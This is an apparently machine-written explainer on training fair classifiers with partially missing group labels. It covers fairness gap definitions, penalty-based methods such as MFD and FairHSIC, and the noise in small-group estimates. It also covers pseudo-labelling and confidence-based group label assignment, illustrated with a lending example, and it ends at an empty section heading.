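# Training fair classifiers when only some examples carry group labels

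## What is a fair classifier, and why are group labels often missing?

A classifier is a computer program that learns to sort cases into categories from past cases whose categories were recorded. Banks use classifiers to help decide on loans, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. A classifier that is right most of the time can still be wrong much more often for one group than for another. Some face-analysis systems, for instance, made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Researchers who study group fairness try to reduce such differences. In this sense, a classifier is fair if its decisions or errors are nearly alike across groups, such as women and men or people of different ethnicities.

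Most methods for training such a classifier assume that the group of every person in the training data is known, but often it isn't. For example, suppose a lender has records of 20,000 closed loans and wants to predict from an application whether the applicant will repay. The lender knows whether each borrower repaid. This is the *target label*, the outcome the classifier learns to predict. But suppose only 2,000 of the borrowers stated their ethnicity. Their stated ethnicities are *group labels*, and the share of training examples that have one is the *group-label ratio*, here 10 percent.

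Jung, Chun and Moon (2021) formalize this situation in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*. Each example consists of features x (the application form), a target label y and a group label a. In the training data, y is recorded for every example, but the group label is recorded for only some. The trained classifier uses only x, so the lender doesn't need to know a new applicant's ethnicity. Group labels are still needed in training, if the training method uses them, and in testing, because measuring a difference between groups requires knowing who is in each group.

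### Three definitions and two gaps

Write Ŷ for the classifier's prediction, Y for the true outcome and A for the group, with Ŷ = 1 meaning "approve" and Y = 1 meaning "repaid". Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, give the three standard definitions for two groups:

Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

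Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Demographic parity compares approval rates and ignores who repaid. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who did repay. Equalized odds adds the same demand for people who defaulted. Some invented counts make the difference concrete. The lender sets aside 200 past borrowers whose group it knows, and runs the classifier on them:

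| | Group 0: borrowers | Group 0: approved | Group 1: borrowers | Group 1: approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 60 | 54 | 50 | 35 |
| Defaulted | 40 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 64 | 100 | 45 |

The classifier approves 64 percent of group 0 and 45 percent of group 1, a demographic parity gap of 19 percentage points. Among those who repaid, it approves 54 of 60 in group 0 (90 percent) and 35 of 50 in group 1 (70 percent), so equal opportunity fails by 20 points. Among those who defaulted, it approves 25 percent in group 0 and 20 percent in group 1. Equalized odds therefore fails by 20 points for those who repaid and by 5 points for those who defaulted.

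With more than two groups or more than two outcomes a single number needs a rule for combining the comparisons. Jung and colleagues take, for each outcome y, the largest difference between any two groups in how often the classifier gets that outcome right:

Δ(y) = max over groups a, a′ of | P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y | A = a′, Y = y) |

ΔM is the largest value of Δ(y) across all outcomes, and ΔA is the average value. In the lender's table, Δ is 20 points for borrowers who repaid. For borrowers who defaulted, the correct decision is to refuse the loan, which happened to 75 percent of group 0 and 80 percent of group 1, so Δ is 5 points. ΔM is therefore 20 points and ΔA is 12.5 points.

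Jung and colleagues call these measures gaps in equal opportunity, although they cover every outcome and not only the favourable one. With two outcomes, ΔM is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. With three or more, ΔM compares only how often the classifier is right for each group, so it could still make quite different kinds of mistake on two groups with the same accuracy.

The definitions can also conflict. In the table, 60 percent of group 0 and 50 percent of group 1 repaid. A perfect classifier would approve exactly those people, which makes ΔM zero but leaves a demographic parity gap of 10 points. A classifier that approved everybody would satisfy all three definitions but be right only 55 percent of the time. A gap figure is therefore nearly meaningless without an accuracy figure.

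Gaps between groups are also hard to measure on small test sets. Approving one more of the 50 people in group 1 who repaid raises that group's rate by two percentage points. Because ΔM is the maximum of several such noisy differences, it tends to be too high when the cells are small. Missing group labels therefore make a gap harder to measure as well as to reduce.

### The fairness penalty and five training methods

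Plain training adjusts a model until its prediction loss, a measure of error over all the training examples, is as small as possible. The usual way to make it fair is to add a second term:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (measure of dependence on group)

The second term is the *fairness penalty*, and the weight λ sets its price. At λ = 0 this is plain training. As λ grows, the model gives up accuracy to bring the groups together, and a large enough λ can push it towards the useless classifier that gives everyone the same answer. (Jiang and colleagues attach their λ to the prediction loss instead, so that a large value in their formula means less attention to fairness. Here λ always multiplies the penalty.)

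The gaps defined above make poor penalties because they count yes-or-no decisions. A tiny change to the model usually changes no decision, so the penalty stays the same and doesn't indicate how to adjust the model. Jiang and colleagues replace the decisions with the model's predicted probabilities. For demographic parity, the penalty is the absolute difference between the mean predicted probabilities of approval in groups 1 and 0. If the means are 0.47 and 0.62, the penalty is 0.15, and it shrinks smoothly as they approach each other. Calculating each mean requires knowing who belongs to that group, so a missing group label stops the calculation.

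Five methods recur in the experiments on partly labelled data. In their standard form, all five need a group label for every example they use.

*MFD* (MMD-based fair distillation; Jung, Moon and two co-authors, 2021) trains two networks, the first for accuracy alone. The second learns to reproduce the first one's internal features, while a penalty discourages those features from differing by group. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two sets of data points by comparing their averages after a kernel function maps the points into a richer space.

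*FairHSIC*, introduced by Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas in 2019, penalizes statistical dependence between a network's features and the group labels. It measures this dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is based on kernels. Jung and colleagues implemented only this part of the original loss, so their FairHSIC results are for a simplified version.

*LBC* (label bias correction), by Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum (2020), changes how much each example counts instead of adding a penalty. It trains a model, measures the gap, reweights the examples to narrow it, and trains again. Repeated full training takes a lot of computation, so Jung and colleagues instead updated the weights every five passes through the data.

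*Adversarial debiasing*, as Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell proposed it in 2018, trains a second network to predict a person's group from the classifier's output. The classifier is trained both to predict well and to make the second network fail. Jung and colleagues found that this method helped little with more than two groups or outcomes, and reported its results on only one dataset.

*Exponentiated gradient*, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2018, enforces fairness without changing the underlying learning algorithm. It turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary classification problems that penalize errors differently for different groups, and it increases the penalty wherever the current model breaks the requirement. The final classifier makes each prediction with a model chosen at random from those trained along the way.

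λ has no common scale across these methods, so comparing MFD and FairHSIC at the same λ would be meaningless. Jung and colleagues searched values from 10 to 30,000 for MFD and from 1 to 3,000 for FairHSIC.

### Why the labels are missing

Group labels are often missing because they are expensive to collect, which is perhaps the most common reason in computer vision. A table of loan records may already have a column for sex, but with photographs somebody has to look at each image and assign a group as well as the target label.

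People also decline to answer. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 14 percent of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta. Job applicants may withhold their gender when the other gender dominates the occupation, and Jiang and colleagues add that older people may withhold their age when applying for entry-level jobs. In these examples, the chance that a label is missing depends on the group itself, which is harder to handle than labels missing at random.

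Group labels can also be missing because the law restricts collecting them. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, apart from listed exceptions. These include a lender's test of its own compliance and information that the lender must collect for monitoring, according to the FDIC's chapter for bank examiners, *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024). Lenders must collect demographic information for certain loans secured on a home, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained in a final rule (2017), so Wang and colleagues go too far in treating credit as a field where demographics are completely unavailable. A bank that offers both mortgages and credit cards may therefore hold group labels for some of its customers and be unable to ask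 the rest.

Regulation B changed twice in 2026, but CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency's page on the regulation, lists no change to the ban on asking about group membership. The April rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results even without intent. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes aimed at particular groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A second rule, issued in May, ended the use of detailed race and ethnicity categories in small-business lending data. Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association sued over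 the April changes on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit. While the April rule stands, lenders have one less legal reason to measure gaps between groups, and they are no freer to collect the labels they would need to do so.

Other American sources of group data may also shrink. Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, describes a September 2026 proposal to drop race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 census, and another to end employers' reporting of their workforce by race and sex. Neither proposal was final as of mid-November.

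In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion and certain other traits unless an exception, such as explicit consent, applies. Article 9 does not list sex or age, but the GDPR's general rules still cover them. The GDPR is being reformed. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, the same news site's file on the reform, still described the amendments as planned.

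The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has already changed. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists as in force, added Article 4a. The article allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, to the extent strictly necessary. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which compares the old and new texts, shows that the clause on data protection now refers to Article 4a instead of Article 10(5). The law firm DLA Piper notes that the safeguards include a condition that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively. The permission also covers other AI systems and the organisations that use them, where the bias could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Cuatrecasas'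 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* points out that the permission does not create a duty to look for bias. It also reports that the European Commission proposed "necessity" and that the Council and Parliament raised this to "strict necessity". The stricter wording could matter for partly labelled data, because if a method works well with group labels on a tenth of the examples, a developer may struggle to argue that collecting the rest is strictly necessary.

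### Three neighbouring problems

Research on missing group labels is closely related to three other lines of work, but results transfer between them less easily than their similar vocabulary suggests.

In one of them, no examples have group labels. Methods for that case mostly find examples on which the model does badly and give them more weight. They aim to raise *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group for which the model is least accurate, which is a different goal from equal treatment. In the lender's table, the classifier is right for 84 percent of group 0 and 75 percent of group 1. Lowering group 0's accuracy to 75 percent would close the gap without helping group 1. Raising group 0's accuracy to 95 percent and group 1's to 80 percent would help group 1 but widen the gap.

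A second line of research deals with group labels that are all present but sometimes wrong. Jiang and colleagues concede that a missing label is, in principle, an extreme case of a wrong one. They argue that the methods for wrong labels still do not transfer to missing ones, partly because several of them need an extra dataset to learn how the errors arise, and such data are much harder to get when labels are missing. In practice the two problems overlap, because filling in missing labels with guesses (pseudo-labels) produces some wrong labels.

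In the third problem, the groups are known but the target labels are scarce, as when a hospital has many patient records and few expert diagnoses. Liang and Li (2026), in *Avoiding Structural Failure Modes in Tabular Fair SSL*, show how a fairness penalty can then undermine learning. Their model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled cases, but only when they are confident. A strong penalty can make most predictions too uncertain to use, so that learning stalls, or it can push the model towards giving everyone the same answer. The lender with 20,000 known repayments doesn't have this problem, because the model can still learn about repayment from every example.

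### Four datasets

Much of the evidence comes from four public datasets. The sizes, targets and groups below are those that Jung and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Size | Target label | Group label | Known fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | over 20,000 face images | age: 0–19, 20–40, over 40 | White, Black, Asian, Indian | an algorithm produced part of the annotation |
| CelebA | about 200,000 face images | blond hair, or "attractive" | gender | "attractive" is subjective and tied to gender |
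| COMPAS | about 5,000 defendants | whether the person reoffends | Caucasian, non-Caucasian | records show arrests, not offences |
| Adult | about 45,000 people | income above $50,000 a year | gender | old data with an arbitrary income cut-off |

UTKFace is the hardest of the four datasets for group fairness, with three outcomes and four groups. An algorithm and human annotators produced its annotations, so the "true" ethnicity in these experiments is a judgement based on appearance. Jung and colleagues dropped the category "Others" and built a test set with equal numbers of images for every combination of group and age class.

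CelebA has 40 yes-or-no attributes for each picture. Several earlier studies chose "attractive" as the target, and one treated it as a stand-in for "getting invited for a job interview in the world of fame". Jung and colleagues also used it at first, but for ethical reasons they moved those results to an appendix and replaced them with results for hair colour.

In the COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica assembled from public records in Broward County, Florida, a person counts as reoffending if they are arrested again. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the target labels are skewed, and ΔM = 0 means only that the classifier predicts those skewed labels equally accurately across groups. The Adult dataset draws on the 1994 US census. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues argued that fairness findings on Adult depend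 heavily on where the income threshold is set, and offered newer census data as a replacement.

Papers can use the same dataset but define the task differently. Liang and Li also use COMPAS and Adult, but their COMPAS groups are men and women, and in their version of Adult the model predicts work class and occupation as well as income. Their gap figures therefore cannot be compared with those of Jung and colleagues.

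The group-label ratio can be similarly misleading because it is a share, not a count. Ten percent of COMPAS is about 500 people, while one percent of CelebA is about 2,000 pictures. All four datasets start with complete group labels, and researchers hide some of them to create the shortage. This lets them compare each result with what full labels would have given, but it also means that no label in these experiments is missing because a person chose to withhold it.

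## What happens if the fairness method uses only the labelled examples?

The lender with 20,000 loan records and 2,000 stated ethnicities can train a fair classifier without guessing anyone's group. In *labelled-only training*, it deletes the 18,000 records without a stated ethnicity and runs an ordinary fairness method on the remaining 2,000. With the *partial penalty*, it learns to predict repayment from all 20,000 records but calculates the fairness penalty only on the 2,000 with group labels.

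Labelled-only training throws away 18,000 known repayments that have nothing wrong with them. Accuracy suffers, and on face images Jung and colleagues found that the result could be less fair than plain training as well. The partial penalty keeps every target label. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, write it as a sum over two datasets:

total loss = average prediction loss over all n examples + λ × (fairness penalty on the m examples with group labels)

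The same idea works for methods without a penalty term. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) adapts a constraint-based method by updating the fairness part from the labelled examples alone, while the classifier still learns from all the examples. But the partial penalty uses only a tenth of the data, which makes the fairness signal noisier and, depending on how the penalty is calculated, weaker.

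### How noisy is a gap between small groups?

UTKFace, the face dataset with four ethnic groups and three age classes, has 20,813 training images in the version that Jung and colleagues used. If 10 percent have group labels, about 2,081 images are spread over 12 combinations of group and class, or about 173 per cell. Suppose the classifier is right 80 percent of the time in every cell. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, of a gap between two cells is then

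√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 173) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

With all the group labels, the error would be 1.4 points. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so with a tenth of the labels it is about 3.2 times as large. These figures assume cells of equal size. The cells in UTKFace vary in size, so the error is even larger for gaps that involve the rarest combinations.

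| UTKFace, if all cells were equal | All group labels | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images per cell | 1,734 | 173 |
| Standard error of a gap between two cells | 1.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Average measured ΔM if the true ΔM is zero | 2.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Labelled images per cell in a batch of 128 | 10.7 | 1.1 |

The third row shows bias as well as noise. If two groups have the same true accuracy, a chance error in either direction produces a positive gap, so the errors can't cancel. Taking the maximum over many comparisons makes this worse, because it tends to select a comparison in which chance has widened the gap. With 173 images per cell, a classifier with no true gap between groups would show a ΔM of about 8.6 points on average, assuming the chance errors are independent and normally distributed.

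Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove part of this with Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. They also simulated 5,000 people divided evenly among 5 to 150 groups. All six summary measures they tried, including the difference between the best and worst group, overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew as the groups got smaller.

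The bias has a simple formula for one of those measures, the variance of accuracy across groups. It equals the average squared standard error of the groups, so one can estimate and subtract it. Lum and colleagues give no such formula for the maximum. They applied a version of the correction to a classifier trained on the Adult census data, comparing true positive rates across race and age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences, but the corrected ones included zero. A developer who relied on the uncorrected intervals might have given up accuracy to close a gap that the data did not establish.

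### Small batches and overfitting

Neural networks learn from small batches of data, which adds another difficulty. A batch of 128 UTKFace images holds about 13 with group labels, to cover 12 cells. On average, about a third of the cells would be empty, and an empty cell has no accuracy to compare. *MIFair* (2026) also estimates its penalty from batches, so it requires batches large enough to include examples from every subgroup. Labelled-only training avoids this problem because every image in its batches has a group label.

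Averaging over many batches doesn't fully solve the problem, because the penalty is usually a curved function of the gap, such as a square or an absolute value, so the average of the batch penalties differs from the penalty on the whole dataset. Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, point out that several earlier fairness methods, including adversarial debiasing, are not guaranteed to converge when trained on batches. They rewrote their own penalty as a maximization problem with a separate term for each example. A batch of any size, even a single example, then gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which to adjust the model. This removes the bias from using batches, but the dataset still has only 2,081 group labels.

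The developer could also draw two batches at each step, one from all the images for the prediction loss and one from the labelled images for the penalty. A small batch would then no longer leave any cell short of examples. But the 2,081 labelled images fill only about 16 batches of 128, so the penalty would use each one about ten times during one pass through the full dataset. The network might learn to treat the groups equally on those images but not on others.

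This is overfitting of fairness rather than accuracy. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) measures it as the difference between the fairness gap in the population and the fairness gap on the training set. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives conditions under which a small demographic parity gap in training carries over to the population. The model must not depend too closely on the particular training sample, and neither group can be a vanishingly small share of the population. A large network that has memorized 2,081 faces would not meet the first condition.

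In practice, a method can improve fairness on the training data without improving it on new data. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) reports that a fairness penalty made face-recognition models fairer on the training data but barely changed the fairness gap on new data. A larger penalty reduced accuracy further and still did not significantly improve fairness on new data. Ţifrea and colleagues tested a much more severe shortage, with group labels on 0.1 percent of the data. The gap disappeared on the training data but grew on the test data.

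Their remedy is to train an ordinary classifier on all the target labels, freeze it, and then train a small correction that they add to its scores. The fairness penalty affects only the correction, and a second term, which needs neither target labels nor group labels, keeps the corrected scores close to the original ones. They prove that for linear and logistic regression this gives the same solution as training everything together, for any λ. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but with them the correction can be much simpler than the full model and so has less capacity to memorize. In their experiments, the method did significantly better than the ordinary partial penalty when group labels were scarce.

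### Why random group labels cancel out

To implement the partial penalty, Jung and colleagues gave each unlabelled example a random group drawn from P(A | Y = y), the mix of groups among examples with the same target label. They then ran an ordinary fairness method on the whole dataset. According to their Proposition 2, this has the same effect on the gap as ignoring the randomly labelled examples.

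To prove it, choose an outcome y and two groups a and a′. The difference between the groups in how often the classifier correctly predicts y is a sum over all the inputs x for which it predicts y:

D = Σ [ P(x | a, y) − P(x | a′, y) ]

By Bayes' rule, P(x | a, y) = P(a | x, y) × P(x | y) / P(a | y). Each input therefore contributes

P(x | y) × [ P(a | x, y) / P(a | y) − P(a′ | x, y) / P(a′ | y) ]

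The first ratio compares the chance that this example belongs to group a with group a's share of all the examples with outcome y. For a randomly labelled example, the chance and the share are equal, so both ratios equal 1, the bracket is zero, and the example contributes nothing. This holds for every outcome and every pair of groups, so the example also contributes nothing to ΔM or ΔA.

The published proof omits the condition that P(a | y) must be the mix of groups after the random labels are added to the real ones. If the developer draws the random labels from the mix among the labelled examples, adding them leaves that mix unchanged and the cancellation is exact on average.

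The random examples still have an effect, though. They contribute nothing to the difference, but they do count towards the size of each group, and so they dilute it. If a share r of the examples with outcome y have real group labels, those examples carry only a share r of the total weight, and

measured gap = r × (gap among the labelled examples)

The lender's table from the previous section shows the dilution. Among borrowers who repaid, the classifier approved 90 percent of group 0, 70 percent of group 1, and 80.9 percent overall. Suppose a random 10 percent keep their real group label and the rest get a random one. On average, the apparent approval rate is then 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 80.9 = 81.8 percent in group 0 and 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 80.9 = 79.8 percent in group 1, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2.

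If group labels are missing at random, the gap among the labelled examples matches the gap in the full data, apart from chance. The measured gap therefore shrinks in proportion to the group-label ratio. A penalty based on the squared gap shrinks with the square of the ratio. When 10 percent of the group labels are known, the penalty is 1 percent of its full-label size.

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general version of this result for two groups. Let α be the share of people recorded in group 1 who really belong to group 0, and β the share of people recorded in group 0 who really belong to group 1. If the misrecorded people are otherwise typical of their true group, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β. For random labels, α + β equals 1 − r, so the multiplier is again r.

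### Can a larger λ make up for it?

Whether λ needs to change depends on how the developer averages the penalty. Averaging over only the labelled examples doesn't shrink the gap, so the λ that worked with full labels is still a reasonable starting point. Summing over the labelled examples but dividing by the size of the whole dataset multiplies the gap by r, as random labels do. To restore the penalty's average strength, the developer must then multiply λ by 1/r if the penalty is proportional to the gap, or by 1/r² if it is proportional to the square of the gap. If 10 percent of the examples are labelled, these factors are 10 and 100.

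But a larger λ also multiplies the noise. The next table uses cells the same size as UTKFace's, a true gap of 20 points, and group labels on 10 percent of the images.

| How the gap enters the penalty | Average measured gap | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over labelled examples only | 20 points | 4.3 points | 4.7 |
| Same sum, divided by all examples | 2 points | 0.43 points | 4.7 |
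| One draw of random labels for the rest | 2 points | 1.4 points | 1.5 |

Multiplying λ by ten makes dividing by all examples identical to averaging over the labelled ones. This doesn't work for random labels, because their signal-to-noise ratio stays at 1.5. Proposition 2 holds for the average over all random draws, but a developer who assigns the labels once has a single draw, in which the random examples don't cancel exactly. Random labels are therefore a noisier way to calculate the partial penalty, and results from them probably understate how well that penalty can work. Drawing new random labels throughout training should average out much of the extra noise.

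Jung and colleagues retuned λ at every group-label ratio. Their grids for MFD and FairHSIC spanned a factor of 3,000, which leaves room for a hundredfold increase in λ. The random-label baseline still became less fair on most of their datasets as group labels became scarcer, so the shrinking penalty can't be the whole explanation, and noise is the obvious remaining candidate.

Methods that limit the gap instead of penalizing it face the same problem. Lamy and colleagues show that the limit must shrink by the same factor as the measured gap. To keep the true gap under 5 points with 90 percent random labels, the developer must keep the measured gap under 0.5 points. On UTKFace, nobody could verify a gap that small, because the standard error is 1.4 points even when every image has some kind of label. Lamy and colleagues also note that noisier group labels require more examples.

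### A test with no retuning

*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the partial penalty. The method divides a network's internal features into a part the classifier uses and a part it doesn't. It uses HSIC, the measure of statistical dependence behind FairHSIC, to make the used part depend less on group and the unused part depend more on it. Another loss term clusters the features by target label in the used part and by sensitive group in the unused part.

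The experiment used CelebA to predict "attractive", with gender as the group, and removed the group labels from 10 to 70 percent of the training pictures. Pictures without a group label still counted towards the prediction loss, but not towards the loss terms that involve gender. All settings were the same as for training with full group labels. Results are averages over five runs. Performance was measured by average precision, which reflects how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones, rather than by accuracy.

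| Training | Demographic parity gap (points) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FAIRSPLIT, all group labels | 18.3 | 80.4 |
| 10 percent removed | 21.8 | 81.0 |
| 30 percent removed | 28.0 | 81.4 |
| 50 percent removed | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| 70 percent removed | 46.5 | 84.4 |
| Plain training | 52.8 | 84.5 |
| FAIRSPLIT, all group labels shuffled | 53.4 | 85.4 |

With all the group labels, FAIRSPLIT narrows the gap by 34.5 points compared with plain training. With 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent of the labels, it keeps 90, 72, 47 and 18 percent of that improvement. The improvement is nearly proportional to the group-label ratio down to 50 percent, then falls faster between 50 and 30 percent. This resembles the shrinkage derived above but doesn't confirm the formula, because the formula describes the size of the penalty and not how a network responds to it.

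Average precision rises as the gap widens, and with 70 percent of the labels removed it is almost back to the level of plain training. Lowering λ would have much the same effect. At least one of the terms that involve gender is a plain sum over the labelled pictures, so it weakens when labels are removed. CelebA is large enough that 30 percent of its labels should still be enough to estimate the gap fairly precisely. A weaker penalty therefore seems a better explanation here than a noisier one.

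If so, retuning would recover part of the loss. Shkabrii and colleagues chose the settings that gave the smallest gap among models with at least 95 percent of plain training's average precision. With half the labels removed, the model keeps almost 99 percent, so the penalty could be stronger. They did not try this or test ratios below 30 percent, where noise would matter more.

Shuffling the labels gives every picture a random group, and the improvement disappears. This is a check on the method and a practical counterpart to Proposition 2. Another test used randomly flipped group labels instead of missing ones. Flipping 10 percent gave a gap of 28.3 points, about the same as removing 30 percent, and flipping 30 percent gave 53.1 points, which is no improvement. For this method, at least, wrong group labels did considerably more damage than missing ones.

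## How can the missing group labels be filled in?

The 2,000 borrowers who stated their ethnicity can also help the lender to guess everyone else's. Their records can train a *group classifier*, a model that predicts a borrower's group from the application form, and the lender can run it on the other 18,000. The simplest version, plain pseudo-labelling, has four steps:

1. Train the group classifier on the examples with group labels.
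2. Run it on each of the other examples, which yields a probability for every group.
3. Assign each example its most probable group. This guess is a *pseudo-label*.
4. Run an ordinary fairness method on the whole dataset, treating the pseudo-labels as real group labels.

Filling in the missing group labels means that all 20,000 known repayments can be used for training and for calculating the fairness penalty. Labelled-only training discards some of these repayments, and the partial penalty is calculated on only some of them. Filling in the labels also works with any fairness method.

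Step 3 is the weak point because it gives a borrower with a 51 percent chance of belonging to group 1 the same label as one with a 99 percent chance. Many of the uncertain labels will be wrong, and in the CelebA test by Shkabrii and colleagues, wrong group labels did more damage than missing ones. Most of the refinements below therefore concern the uncertain guesses.

### Random groups for uncertain examples

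Jung and colleagues proposed *Confidence-based Group Label assignment* (CGL), which keeps the confident guesses and replaces the others with random groups. It works as follows:

1. Split the group-labelled examples, with 80 percent for training and 20 percent for validation.
2. Train the group classifier on the training part.
3. Use the validation part to choose a confidence threshold τ.
4. For each example without a group label, take the probability of its most likely group. If it is above τ, assign that group.
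5. Otherwise, draw a group at random from P(A | Y = y), the mix of groups among labelled examples with the same target label.
6. Run an ordinary fairness method on the whole dataset.

Choosing the threshold τ leaves CGL with fewer group-labelled examples to train its group classifier. On UTKFace with 10 percent of the group labels, CGL trains the classifier on about 1,665 faces and uses about 416 to choose τ. In the code that Jung and colleagues published, plain pseudo-labelling needs no threshold and trains on all 2,081.

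The developer chooses the τ that correctly sorts the most validation guesses, placing right guesses above τ and wrong guesses at or below it. In an invented example, the group classifier labels five validation photographs from a dataset with four ethnic groups. Its confidence is 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.45, and its guesses at 0.90 and 0.45 are wrong.

| τ | Right guesses above τ | Wrong guesses at or below τ | Total |
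|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.92 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A τ of 0.60 does best, although it accepts one wrong guess. We can now apply it to five photographs without group labels. Suppose the labelled people over 40 are 50 percent White, 20 percent Black, 10 percent Asian and 20 percent Indian, and the labelled people under 20 are 30 percent White, 20 percent Black, 30 percent Asian and 20 percent Indian.

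| Photograph | Age class | Most likely group | Confidence | Plain pseudo-label | CGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 40 | White | 0.97 | White | White |
| 2 | 0–19 | Asian | 0.82 | Asian | Asian |
| 3 | over 40 | Indian | 0.64 | Indian | Indian |
| 4 | over 40 | Black | 0.52 | Black | random, from the over-40 mix |
| 5 | 0–19 | Indian | 0.38 | Indian | random, from the 0–19 mix |

The random draw ignores the face, so CGL labels photograph 4 White half the time, even though it has a 52 percent chance of showing a Black person. This makes the labels less accurate. But as the previous section showed, the effects of randomly assigned groups on the gap cancel out on average, so photographs 4 and 5 still help the model learn about age while having little systematic effect on the fairness penalty.

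When the threshold τ is 1, every unlabelled example gets a random group, which amounts to the partial penalty. When τ is 0, every guessed group is kept, which is plain pseudo-labelling. In an experiment on UTKFace with 10 percent of the group labels, thresholds in between gave better accuracy and a smaller ΔM than either extreme, and the search chose a threshold near the best one. Each result was an average of only two runs. The paper's discussion of this experiment mistakenly swaps τ = 0 and τ = 1.

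With only two groups, CGL should come out close to plain pseudo-labelling, though the paper does not discuss this. Lowering τ to accept another batch of guesses raises the count only if more than half of them are right, so the search tends to accept guesses down to the confidence at which they are right half the time. With four groups, the most likely group can easily have a chance below one half, as in photograph 5. With two groups, guesses should be right at least half the time unless the group classifier does worse than a coin toss, so the search should reject very few of them, except because of chance errors in a small validation set. This is consistent with Jung and colleagues' results, in which CGL had the most notable advantage on UTKFace, the only one of their four datasets with more than two groups.

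### When is a random group better than the best guess?

Proposition 1 in the same paper gives a theoretical reason for the random draws. It assumes two groups. Write p for the true probability that an example belongs to group 1, given its features and its target label, and π for group 1's share of the examples with that target label. The previous section's formula for an example's influence on the gap then becomes

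P(x | y) × [ p / π − (1 − p) / (1 − π) ]

Plain pseudo-labelling replaces p with 1 or 0. A random draw replaces it with π, which makes the bracket zero. If the groups are of equal size, the bracket takes these values:

| True p | True influence | With a pseudo-label | Error | With a random group | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
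| 0.90 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |

Below 0.75 the random group gives the smaller error, and above it the pseudo-label does. In general, the break-even point for a guess of group 1 is (1 + π)/2. For a guess of group 0, group 0's share replaces π. A single τ that is safe for both guesses therefore can't exceed (1 + the smaller group's share)/2. If the smaller group makes up 10 percent of the examples, this limit is 0.55, and the proposition then justifies random draws for very few people.

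The proposition gives CGL only limited support. It assumes that p is known, but in practice the group classifier estimates p from the features alone. Jung and colleagues left out the target label to avoid training a separate group classifier for every outcome. The proposition also concerns the influence of each example, not the total gap, as they acknowledge. Errors of opposite sign cancel in the total, so the method with larger individual errors can still estimate the gap more accurately. Finally, the proposition implies a different threshold from the one found by the search. With two groups of equal size, random groups are better under the proposition up to a confidence of 0.75, while the search's threshold allows any guess that is more likely right than wrong.

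An experiment on UTKFace supports this more directly. Jung and colleagues built an "oracle" group classifier by replacing only the wrong guesses with random groups. With the oracle's labels, MFD, the distillation method from the opening section, produced a much fairer model than with plain pseudo-labels. CGL came close to the oracle, even though it keeps some confident wrong guesses. Wrong guesses apparently do more harm when they depend on a person's appearance than when they are random.

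### Dropping uncertain examples

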